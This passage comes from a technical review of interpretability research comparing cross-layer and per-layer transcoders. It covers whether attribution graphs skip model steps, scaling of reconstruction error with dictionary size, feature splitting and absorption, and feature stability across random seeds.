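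Software can save time by looking up only the decoder vectors of active features, since most features are inactive on any given token. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented this, but they estimated that it could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to $L/2$. Draye and colleagues' library switches to this method automatically once few enough features are active.

### A comparison on vision transformers

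CLTs do not have a clear advantage in every kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compares CLTs with PLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has one summary token, which it uses to produce its final representation of the image.

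The researchers replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers of one version of CLIP with transcoders and did not correct the transcoders' errors. The model then classified each image by choosing the class name whose text representation was closest to the image's. Both kinds of transcoder used the same sparsity rule, with at most 128 active features per token in each layer. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

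| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

When the transcoders replaced the MLPs only for the summary token, accuracy stayed close to the original with both kinds, and the CLT was ahead by less than half a percentage point. When they replaced the MLPs for every token, accuracy fell noticeably and the PLTs were ahead by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

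One possible reason is that cross-layer decoders are less useful for patches. In a related version of CLIP, Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much each layer's features contributed to the CLT's reconstruction of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of a layer came mostly from that layer's own features for patches, but from features in many layers for the summary token.

This result differs from the one for 18L, where CLTs reproduced the original model's predictions more often than PLTs did. But classification accuracy is a coarse measure, because the image's representation can change a lot without changing which class name is closest. It also doesn't measure path length, so a PLT with a chain of seven near-identical features and a CLT with a single feature would score the same if they led to the same class.

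## Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps that the model takes?

In at least one small network with known steps, a CLT skips a step, and the usual training objective encourages this. Researchers are less sure how often this happens in language models, because they have no list of the model's true steps to compare the graph with.

### A network with two known steps

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes

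$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = ReLU(a - b - 1), \quad f = ReLU(b - a - 1), \quad g = ReLU(c - d - 1), \quad h = ReLU(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. If $b$ is true and $a$ is false, $f$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

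$$i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can change one without disturbing the others.

Lange and colleagues then trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, along with a set of PLTs for comparison. Both reconstructed the two layers perfectly. The second-layer PLT read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the whole expression was true, like the neuron $i$.

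The CLT had about two active features per input, all in the first layer. These features wrote the value of $i$ directly, using their decoders for the second layer. A graph built from this CLT would show one route from the inputs to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and another from the inputs straight to $i$. The original network has no direct route to $i$, because only its second-layer neuron writes to $i$'s direction.

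The CLT used only eight of its first-layer features, and they worked as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the expression is true. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

### Why zero error does not imply the right mechanism

A hand-made lookup table, simpler than the one the CLT learned, shows how a single step can replace two. Consider the feature

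$$ReLU(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

For the input 1, −1, 1, −1, the four terms add up to 4 and the feature's activation is 1. For each of the other 15 inputs, they add up to 2 or less and the feature is inactive. Three more features, with some of the signs reversed, can each activate on one of the other three true cases. If each of the four features writes 1 to $i$'s direction, together they reproduce $i$ exactly.

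The reconstruction error is therefore zero on every input, and so are the error nodes. This gives the graph a perfect replacement score even though it shows the wrong circuit.

The difference appears when a researcher intervenes between the layers. Take the input 1, −1, 1, −1, for which $e$ and $g$ are both 1, and erase $g$ before the second layer reads it. The original network then computes $ReLU(1 + 0 - 1) = 0$, so its answer changes from true to false. The PLT's answer also changes, because its second layer reads the same values. But the CLT wrongly predicts no change, because its lookup feature had already written $i = 1$ in the first layer.

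As a different test, a reader suggested running both models on inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether their outputs diverge. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but argued that faithfulness requires more. For example, two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

The hand-made lookup table supports Lange's point. As long as all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, including fractions, both the original network and the lookup table compute

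$$ReLU(|a - b| + |c - d| - 3)$$

Neither difference can exceed 2 in this range, so the formula is positive only when both are greater than 1. In that case, the original's first layer contributes $|a-b| - 1$ and $|c-d| - 1$, and its second layer subtracts another 1. The two mechanisms give the same output for every input in the range, but they can differ outside it. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. The trained CLT used different features, so its outputs on fractional inputs could differ from the original's even within the range.

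Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters, given that one layer is enough to compute the function. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that the original used two steps. The answer also depends on the researcher's goal. The lookup table is good enough for predicting outputs on familiar inputs, but a researcher who wants to find and change the intermediate result needs a graph that contains it.

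### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. It doesn't reward keeping the model's steps separate.

In the Boolean network, the shortcut is sparser. If the features simply copied the network's neurons, an average of 1.25 would be active: 1 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, since the expression is true for 4 of the 16 inputs. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a lookup table, with one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron. Each feature could write the outputs of both layers, so the average would be 0.75. A PLT could use the same lookup table in its first layer, but it would still need a second-layer feature, which would bring its average to 1.

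The penalty for the JumpReLU CLT also makes it cheap to write to additional layers. It depends on the norm of all a feature's decoder vectors joined together, and joined vectors follow Pythagoras's theorem. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the norm is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

Writing to nine layers therefore costs 3 before the tanh is applied. Nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would cost 9.

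The tanh widens the gap for strong features because it caps the penalty on each one. Suppose the activation, the length of each decoder vector and the constant $c$ are all 1, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty weight. One feature that writes to nine layers then adds $\lambda\tanh(3)$, or just under $\lambda$, to the penalty. Nine separate features add $9\lambda\tanh(1)$, or about $6.9\lambda$.

The same applies to a circuit with two steps. If a feature already writes to one layer, adding an equal decoder vector for another raises its penalty from $\tanh(1)$ to $\tanh(\sqrt{2})$, an increase of 0.13. Activating a new feature for the second step adds 0.76, six times as much.

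CLTs trained with TopK have a fixed number of active features and no penalty on decoder norms, so additional decoder vectors don't add to a sparsity penalty. In the Cross-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues, they may even help a feature get selected, because the method ranks features by a score that grows with the combined norm of their decoders.

A shortcut is only useful, however, if the early features can predict what the later layer will do. Predicting a complicated function can take a very large lookup table. If the Boolean network had to check $n$ XOR pairs instead of two, it would need $2n + 1$ neurons, whereas a table of the true cases would need $2^n$ features. For 20 pairs, the network would need 41 neurons and the table more than a million features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their example has only 16 inputs and that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems.

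The sparsity penalty would be low even for the million-feature table, since only one of its features is active at a time. The size of the dictionary and the amount of training data limit how much a CLT can memorise. A CLT for a language model could memorise the most common combinations and use features in later layers for the rest. If so, skipped steps would be most likely on frequent, predictable text.

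### PLTs can also learn the wrong mechanism

PLTs have a similar weakness within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates it on a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(-x_i)$$

Each output depends on just one input. When Olah trained a transcoder on random data in which many inputs were zero, it learned almost exactly these features, two for each input.

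He then made one particular point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognised $p$ and wrote all of it at once:

$$p \cdot ReLU(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers the transcoder learns. The features for the first three inputs also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$. The original network has no special mechanism for $p$, so the transcoder memorised something the network did not.

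The new feature reduces the number of features active on $p$ from three to one. When $p$ makes up 5% of the data, this lowers the average number of active features per example by 0.1. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The memorised feature gives the right output on $p$ but can respond wrongly to small changes in the input. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the feature's activation on $p$ is 1. If the second input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network raises only the second output, but the memorised feature's activation rises to 1.1, which raises all three outputs.

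Olah describes the results as preliminary, but they matter for language models because ordinary text contains many repeated passages. A transcoder could learn a feature specific to a common phrase, even if the model processes that phrase the same way it processes other text.

In the artificial model of *Sparse Transformer*, low error also did not mean that the transcoder had found the right parts. It reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 0.01, but its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Given that this is an average, some directions may have been nearly exact and others badly wrong.

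There are similar hints in real models. Lindsey and colleagues point to research suggesting that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain features that act as lookup tables for different combinations of inputs. The graphs may account for each sum correctly without showing the general method.

However, each layer of a PLT has to work from its own input, which limits the mistakes it can make. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms, which are probably the same if their memory has to match after every operation. A CLT can memorise a function within a layer, as a PLT can, but it can also bypass the layers in between.

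### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer and an average L0 of 12 to 15 per layer. They trained all the PLTs together, with one loss summed over the layers, so that the PLTs, like the CLT, could use more features in some layers than in others.

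In the CLT, L0 was often more than three times as high in layer 0, the model's first layer, as in later layers. The first layer is unlikely to simply need more features, because the PLTs had a similar L0 in every layer.

Still, the uneven L0 doesn't prove that the CLT skips steps. CLTs are supposed to replace a chain of features that only amplify an early feature with that one feature, which also lowers L0 in later layers. Lange and colleagues recognise that a feature that truly persists through ten layers can look identical to one that skips the steps in those layers.

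The pattern was different on Qwen3-8B-Base, where the Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues both had their highest L0 at layer 16 of 36, not in the first layer. Those CLTs had more features than the GPT-2 CLT and 32 times as much training data, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from the training.

### Which layers get the credit

Lange and colleagues also compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B, using the open CLT from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised passages, sentences from the internet and prompts they wrote themselves. The number of prompts is 60 in their text but 45 in the caption of the results figure.

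For each graph, they kept only the edges with positive weights and calculated how much of their total weight came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \le n} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}{\sum_{l} \sum_{e \in E_l} w_e}$$

$E_l$ is the set of edges from features in layer $l$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. With PLTs, $C(n)$ rose roughly in a straight line, so every layer contributed a similar amount. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

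This measure exaggerates the difference because it assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where the feature reads. Suppose seven layers each add 1 unit to the same concept. The measure gives each layer one-seventh of the credit with PLTs, but gives the first layer all of it with a CLT that uses a single feature for the whole chain, even though no step has been lost. The CLT and the PLTs also came from different projects, so differences in their training may have contributed to the gap.

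Even so, such an extreme concentration is hard to explain by amplification alone, unless the later layers of Gemma 2 2B compute almost nothing new on these prompts. A better test would compare the directions that each CLT feature writes to different layers. Lange and colleagues suggest that if one layer writes a direction nearly perpendicular to what a later layer writes, the later layer is computing something different and the circuit has more than one step. In the Copenhagen example, this would distinguish an amplified "Copenhagen" vector from a new "Denmark" vector. But the test could give false alarms if the model represents the same concept in different directions at different depths.

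CLTs don't skip every step. Lindsey and colleagues note that the original graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic built with a CLT, revealed mechanisms for multi-step reasoning. A direct path in a graph isn't always a mistake either, since a model could well use both direct and multi-step routes. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of Gemma 2 2B showed a route to "Austin" through "Texas" as well as shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin".

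### Cross-layer decoders and neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski took a different approach and asked whether the features that write to many layers resemble anything in the original MLPs. They studied two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama-3.2-1B. For each feature, they measured how closely its encoder matched that of the most similar neuron in the same layer. They also calculated a cross-layer decoder ratio:

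$$CLDR = \frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \|W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \|W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|^2}$$

Here $W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell'$. The ratio is 0 for a feature that writes only to its own layer and 0.8 for one that writes equally to its own layer and four later ones.

In all four layers examined in each model, features with higher ratios matched neurons less closely, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that did not resemble a neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. Late layers also had a separate group of neuron-like features with ratios around 0.5.

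Shabalin and Piotrowski tentatively conclude that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model. The correlation fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. If several layers compute a concept together, the best CLT feature for it would write to all of them and might not match any single neuron. A feature that copies one neuron would have little need to write to other layers, because a neuron writes only to its own layer.

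### The MIT licence

In one case, the two kinds of transcoder support different explanations of what the model is doing. The MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma 2 2B reaches "and/or", it predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had only memorised the text or was also using its general knowledge of grammar.

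The PLT graph suggests that it does both. Late in the model, at the word "or", there are two important supernodes:

- One promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". Its inputs come from features that recognise the "and/or" construction and features for software licences. It also has direct connections from tokens specific to the MIT licence, which may reflect memorisation.
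- The other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". Its inputs come from the verbs in the list and from features related to software and law.

Together, they select a word that means "sell" and has the right form. On this reading, the general circuits are always active, and a few memorised features adjust their prediction to match the licence.

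The CLT graph also contains an important feature for forms of "sell" and one that activates at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these features get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues could not find a counterpart to the present-tense supernode. From this graph alone, they would have concluded that the model had memorised the licence rather than using general grammar.

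### Testing the present-tense features

To see whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features activated where expected on 11 of the 20 verb prompts and on none of the controls.

They then steered two of these features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, with a strength of −0.7. On the MIT licence, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". They also invented a licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active there, and steering them moved the model's predictions from the present tense towards participles such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

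These tests show that the features are not just part of a memorised licence. If the original model uses them in both texts, a CLT that absorbs them into a feature for the MIT licence hides a step that the model also takes elsewhere.

The steering test is weaker evidence that the model uses them in this way. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so layers 22 and 25 are near or at the end. If a vector there promotes present-tense verbs, subtracting it will probably make those verbs less likely, whether or not the model normally relies on it. The features also did not activate on 9 of the 20 verb prompts, so they cannot be the model's only mechanism for such lists.

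Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case, because the model may use a shallow lookup for the licence while the PLTs add an intermediate step that the model does not take. A reader objected that this CLT might have missed just one feature. Lange replied that the training objective would produce missing features in the middle of the model, and that the team was working on more case studies. He also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest kind. If the CLT fails on the licence in this way, its graph for the licence deserves less trust.

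To decide between the two theories, researchers would need to stop the late layers of the original model from reading the verb-list information while leaving everything else unchanged. If "sell" became much less likely than "selling", the model must be using that information. If the prediction didn't change, the memorisation theory would look more plausible.

### Proposed changes to CLT training

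Lange and colleagues consider penalising each layer's decoder the most promising option. The penalty would use the sum of the layers' decoder norms instead of the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes equally to $N$ layers would then have a penalty of $N$ before the tanh is applied, the same total as $N$ separate features.

They had not tested it, but a reader who had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that it barely changed how L0 was spread across layers. The modification widened the range of decoder norms, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

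The tanh may explain the disappointing result. In the earlier example with nine layers, the change raises the feature's penalty only from $\tanh(3) = 0.995$ to $\tanh(9)$, which is almost exactly 1, while the penalty for nine separate features is still 6.9. With a much smaller constant, $c = 0.1$, the change raises the penalty more, from 0.29 to 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the separate features. To remove the single feature's advantage altogether, researchers would have to apply the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and add up the results. But a CLT trained this way would be less likely to merge amplification chains, so its graphs might become as long as those of PLTs.

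Each CLT feature could be limited to writing to the next few layers, for example five. For a model with 80 layers, this would require about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute. Lange and colleagues expect this limit to prevent the worst cases, in which a feature bypasses most of the model, but shorter skips would still be possible. The two steps in the Boolean network are in neighbouring layers, so the CLT could have skipped the second even if its features could write only one layer ahead.

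Training could also penalise large differences in L0 between layers, but this might force a layer that does little to have features it doesn't need.

**Matching the model's internal behaviour.** Another proposal by Lange and colleagues is to reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer. Olah suggests matching the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. The additional penalty is

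$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would be very expensive, so Olah estimates the penalty by multiplying both matrices by random vectors and comparing the results.

In the absolute-value network, this removed the feature that had memorised $p$, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but are barely active. He also doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include small effects from those things, which a good transcoder should leave out.

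Olah tested this on a single layer. For a CLT, the result would depend on which Jacobians researchers compared. In the Boolean network, the hand-made lookup table computes $i$ from the original inputs by the same function as the network, so the Jacobians from those inputs to $i$ would match almost everywhere despite the shortcut. The Jacobian of the second layer alone would expose the shortcut, because the real second layer responds to changes in $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ when the expression is true, while the CLT has no active feature there.

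Matching every layer in this way would also penalise the merging that makes CLT graphs short. When a later MLP amplifies "Copenhagen", its output depends on the "Copenhagen" vector it reads, but a CLT feature that wrote the amplified vector in advance does not respond to changes at that layer. Researchers would therefore have to decide how much of the amplification to leave out of the graph.

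## How do dictionary size and random seed change the features in a circuit?

A larger dictionary leaves less error in an attribution graph, but its features tend to be narrower, so several may appear where a smaller dictionary had one. The random seed can matter as much. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same kind of transcoder twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. They found that 70% to 98% of the features in one run had no close match in the other, depending on dictionary size.

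### What a larger dictionary buys

To measure the effect of size, Zhuo and colleagues trained a series of CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, all on the same amount of text. Let $m$ be the number of features per layer and $k$ the number of active features per token, averaged over layers. The average FVU followed two power laws, one fitted at $k = 10$ and the other at $m = 32768$:

$$FVU \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad FVU \propto k^{-0.13}$$

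Doubling the number of features, $m$, reduces FVU by about 11% ($2^{-0.16} \approx 0.895$), and doubling the number active per token, $k$, reduces it by about 9%. If the laws held at any scale, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many features ($2^{1/0.16}$) or about 207 times as many active ones ($2^{1/0.13}$). Starting from 1.2 million features and 360 active per token, that would be about 90 million features or 75,000 active per token.

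However, the laws were fitted over a narrow range, with $m$ between 8,192 and 32,768 and $k$ between 5 and 20. Suppose 10 percentage points of error would remain however large the dictionary was. A curve with this floor can match the fitted law for $m$ at both ends of the range and differ from it by only 0.1 percentage points in the middle. On that curve, halving FVU would take about 700 times as many features, instead of the 76 times implied by the fitted law.

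Zhuo and colleagues argue that earlier work could not isolate the effect of size, because JumpReLU controls sparsity only through a penalty, so L0 changes as the dictionary grows. This criticism only partly applies to the results of Ameisen and colleagues. As their CLTs for 18L grew, error fell while L0 stayed roughly constant. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they raised the penalty as the CLTs grew, and L0 and error fell together, so extra active features can't explain the improvement. But they also trained the larger CLTs for longer, so some of the gain may come from that.

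Their larger CLTs also scored better on two automated interpretability tests. However, these tests score each feature separately, and a feature can be easy to recognise because it is very specific. A graph made of very specific features may be harder to read, even if each feature is clearer.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features represent one general concept. The training objective encourages splitting whenever the MLP's output for a concept varies slightly with context. Suppose an MLP writes (1, 0.3) for a city in a travel article and (1, −0.3) for a city in a sports report. A single "city" feature would write the average, (1, 0), and leave a squared error of 0.09 each time. Two narrower features would leave no error. Only one of them is active on any token, so L0 doesn't rise. The split only requires one more feature in the dictionary,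 which is easier to fit in a larger dictionary.

Feature absorption is a related problem in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases because more specific features cover them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. If a dictionary has a "US city" feature and a "New York" feature, both should be active on "New York". But if the "New York" feature also writes the "US city" vector, the "US city" feature can stay inactive there without changing the output. Using one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty or, in a TopK transcoder, allows another feature to be active.

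Neither problem shows up in the error nodes, because the reconstruction is at least as accurate as before. The replacement score can even improve. But a graph for a prompt about New York would have no "US city" node, while a graph for the same question about Chicago would have one. A researcher who compared the two graphs might wrongly conclude that the model handles the cities differently.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for feature splitting with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each candidate they found was active on only some. The features also appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

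The test is strict, since a feature with an independent 90% chance of being active on each suitable prompt would be active on all twelve only 28% of the time. The result therefore rules out a perfectly general feature but not a fairly general one with a few gaps. It also concerns a single word, and the model may produce "during" through several mechanisms that have no step in common. The trend with dictionary size is more informative, because only the CLT changed while the model and prompts stayed the same.

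A smaller CLT might give more general features, but it would capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues also found slight signs that larger CLTs predict the effects of interventions less faithfully.

### Grouping features by hand

In practice, researchers mostly deal with splitting after training, by merging features into supernodes. For example, 18L completes *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

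Edges are linear contributions, so a researcher can compute a supernode's edges by adding up those of its members. This works well only if the members affect a later node in the same direction. If one member adds 3 to the node and another subtracts 2, the combined edge is +1, which hides the size of both effects. Ameisen and colleagues therefore try to group features that promote one another and whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

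Deciding which similarities should count is harder. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors or graph edges, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

The same features could therefore be grouped together on one prompt but not on another. A "Digital" feature might be grouped with features for other words that start with D in an acronym, but with a feature for "electronic" in a text about music. The features in a supernode also need not share a single meaning. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode contains features for "Michael", for Michael Jordan and for other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

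This flexibility in grouping features complicates comparisons between dictionaries. Suppose a small dictionary has one "Texas" feature and a large one has eight. After grouping, both graphs may show the same "Texas" box, which could be right if the eight features do the same job. But a researcher who has seen the first graph may look for that box in the second and regroup the features until it appears. The comparison would be fairer if the researcher fixed the grouping rule before building the second graph, or if someone who hadn't seen the first graph grouped the features in the second.

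Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and left readers to judge. They acknowledge that grouping features takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping also makes it hard to study how a mechanism generalises, because another prompt may activate different members of the same group.

### Nested dictionaries

Another approach is to train a Matryoshka dictionary, which contains both general and specific features. During training, the transcoder sometimes has to reconstruct the MLP output using only the features at the start of the dictionary. Because these features must work without the narrower ones that come later, they should represent common, general concepts, while the later features add detail.

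Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a Matryoshka transcoder with 262,144 features on Qwen 3 4B. At each training step, they drew a random cut-off between 20,480 and 262,144 and selected active features only from those before it. They then repeated their test with two-word phrases. The best Matryoshka feature fired on the right phrase for 21.7% of the phrases, compared with 2.6% for the best feature of an ordinary TopK transcoder. However, the two transcoders were about equally good at distinguishing texts with the phrase from texts without it.

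This is a clear improvement, but in recognizing specific phrases. It doesn't show that the early features are more general or that they avoid splitting and absorption. Even the smallest cut-off allowed 20,480 features, more than twice the number of neurons in the MLP, so the early features didn't have to be very broad. Repeating the "during" test with ordinary and Matryoshka transcoders would address the problem more directly.

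### Do the same features appear with another seed?

A transcoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. If its features correspond to something definite in the model, training with a different seed should produce roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that most of an SAE's features do not reappear when the seed changes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained two TopK transcoders of each size, with 64 active features per token. They called a feature recurring if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. They also counted neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single MLP neuron.

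| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Recurring features that are neuron features | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 | 13.7% |

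A dictionary about 32 times as large had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. In the four larger dictionaries, the recurring features were more active than the average feature, but they accounted for less than a third of all activations at every dictionary size.

Neuron features were far more stable than other features. Between 89% and 94% of neuron features recurred, depending on the dictionary. Of the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest.

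Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most recurring features are neuron features, and that larger dictionaries won't yield many new stable ones. The table supports the first claim up to 256,000 features, but at one million, neuron features are slightly less than half of the recurring features. Larger dictionaries did yield new stable features that are not copies of neurons, though very few for their size. Between the smallest and the largest dictionary, the number of recurring neuron features grew by about 2,900, while the number of other recurring features grew from 2,200 to 11,500.

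A feature that doesn't recur may still be meaningful. One run might split "Copenhagen" by language and the other by topic. No single feature would then have a match, but a supernode of all the Copenhagen features could be much the same in both. Similarly, if the model represents something as a position along a curve, two runs could place their features at different points on it. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not look for such approximate matches. They also compared the transcoders' weights rather than graphs built from them, so their results don't show how often a second seed would change the explanation of a prompt.

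### The training method matters as much as the seed

The same researchers repeated the experiment with a second training program, which they used to train both TopK and JumpReLU transcoders. The table compares dictionaries with 262,000 features. Many of these features were rarely or never active, so the table also gives the number that were active at least once on about 200,000 tokens.

| Transcoder | Features in use | Recurring features | Recurring features relative to those in use | Neuron features |
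|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, main program | 259,000 | 21,000 | 8% | 14,000 |
| TopK, second program | 83,000 | 28,000 | 34% | 14,000 |
| JumpReLU, second program | 202,000 | 67,000 | 33% | 13,000 |

With JumpReLU, three times as many features recurred as with the main TopK program. The 13,000 neuron features could make up at most a fifth of these, so at least 54,000 recurring features are something else, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what they are. The claim that stable features are mostly neuron features has therefore been shown for only one training method. This matters because many researchers trace circuits with the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and the open transcoders for Qwen-3, which are JumpReLU transcoders.

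The activation function may not be the main cause of the difference, since TopK, when trained with the second program, did about as well as JumpReLU relative to the number of features in use. The two programs differ in several ways, including the initial size of the encoder weights.

The random starting weights may explain part of the instability between seeds. In the main program, the encoders of neuron features ended training nearly perpendicular to their starting directions. Other features often stayed closer to theirs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between the encoder before and after training. Two seeds give almost perpendicular starting directions, so the more of its starting direction a feature keeps, the less likely it is to match a feature from the other run.

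Simple geometry shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two features each keep a cosine similarity of $c$ with their own starting direction. Even if training taught both exactly the same thing, the cosine similarity between their encoders could be at most

$$1 - c^2$$

For $c = 0.48$, the limit is 0.77, just above the 0.7 threshold for a match. Once $c$ exceeds about 0.55, the limit falls below the threshold and the pair cannot match. Many of the main program's features had a higher $c$ than this, so some of those that failed to recur may have learned the same thing in both runs, with a random remnant added. Shabalin and Piotrowski started a JumpReLU transcoder with encoder weights of the same size, and most of its active features moved well away from their starting directions.

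### What counts as a neuron feature

The MLPs in these models are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input $x$. If $w_{gate}$ and $w_{up}$ are the two sets of weights and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate} \cdot x, \quad u = w_{up} \cdot x$$

When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly $gu$. The direction in which it changes fastest is then

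$$\nabla a \approx u\, w_{gate} + g\, w_{up}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equally large, this is proportional to $w_{up} + w_{gate}$ when $u$ is positive and to $w_{up} - w_{gate}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski use these two directions as the neuron's encoders, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B count as 20,480 units. Each neuron's decoder is the vector it adds to the MLP output, with the vector's sign reversed for negative activations.

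A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above a threshold with those of a single neuron. In most transcoders, neuron features form a distinct cluster, but the threshold that best separates them varies. The researchers mostly use 0.6 or 0.7.

The choice affects the results. The table gives the share of all feature activations that came from neuron features. The first set of values is for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The second is averaged over the second half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7. The Gemma transcoders are the sparser versions from Gemma Scope 2.

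| Model | One layer, threshold 0.6 | Second half, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 53% |
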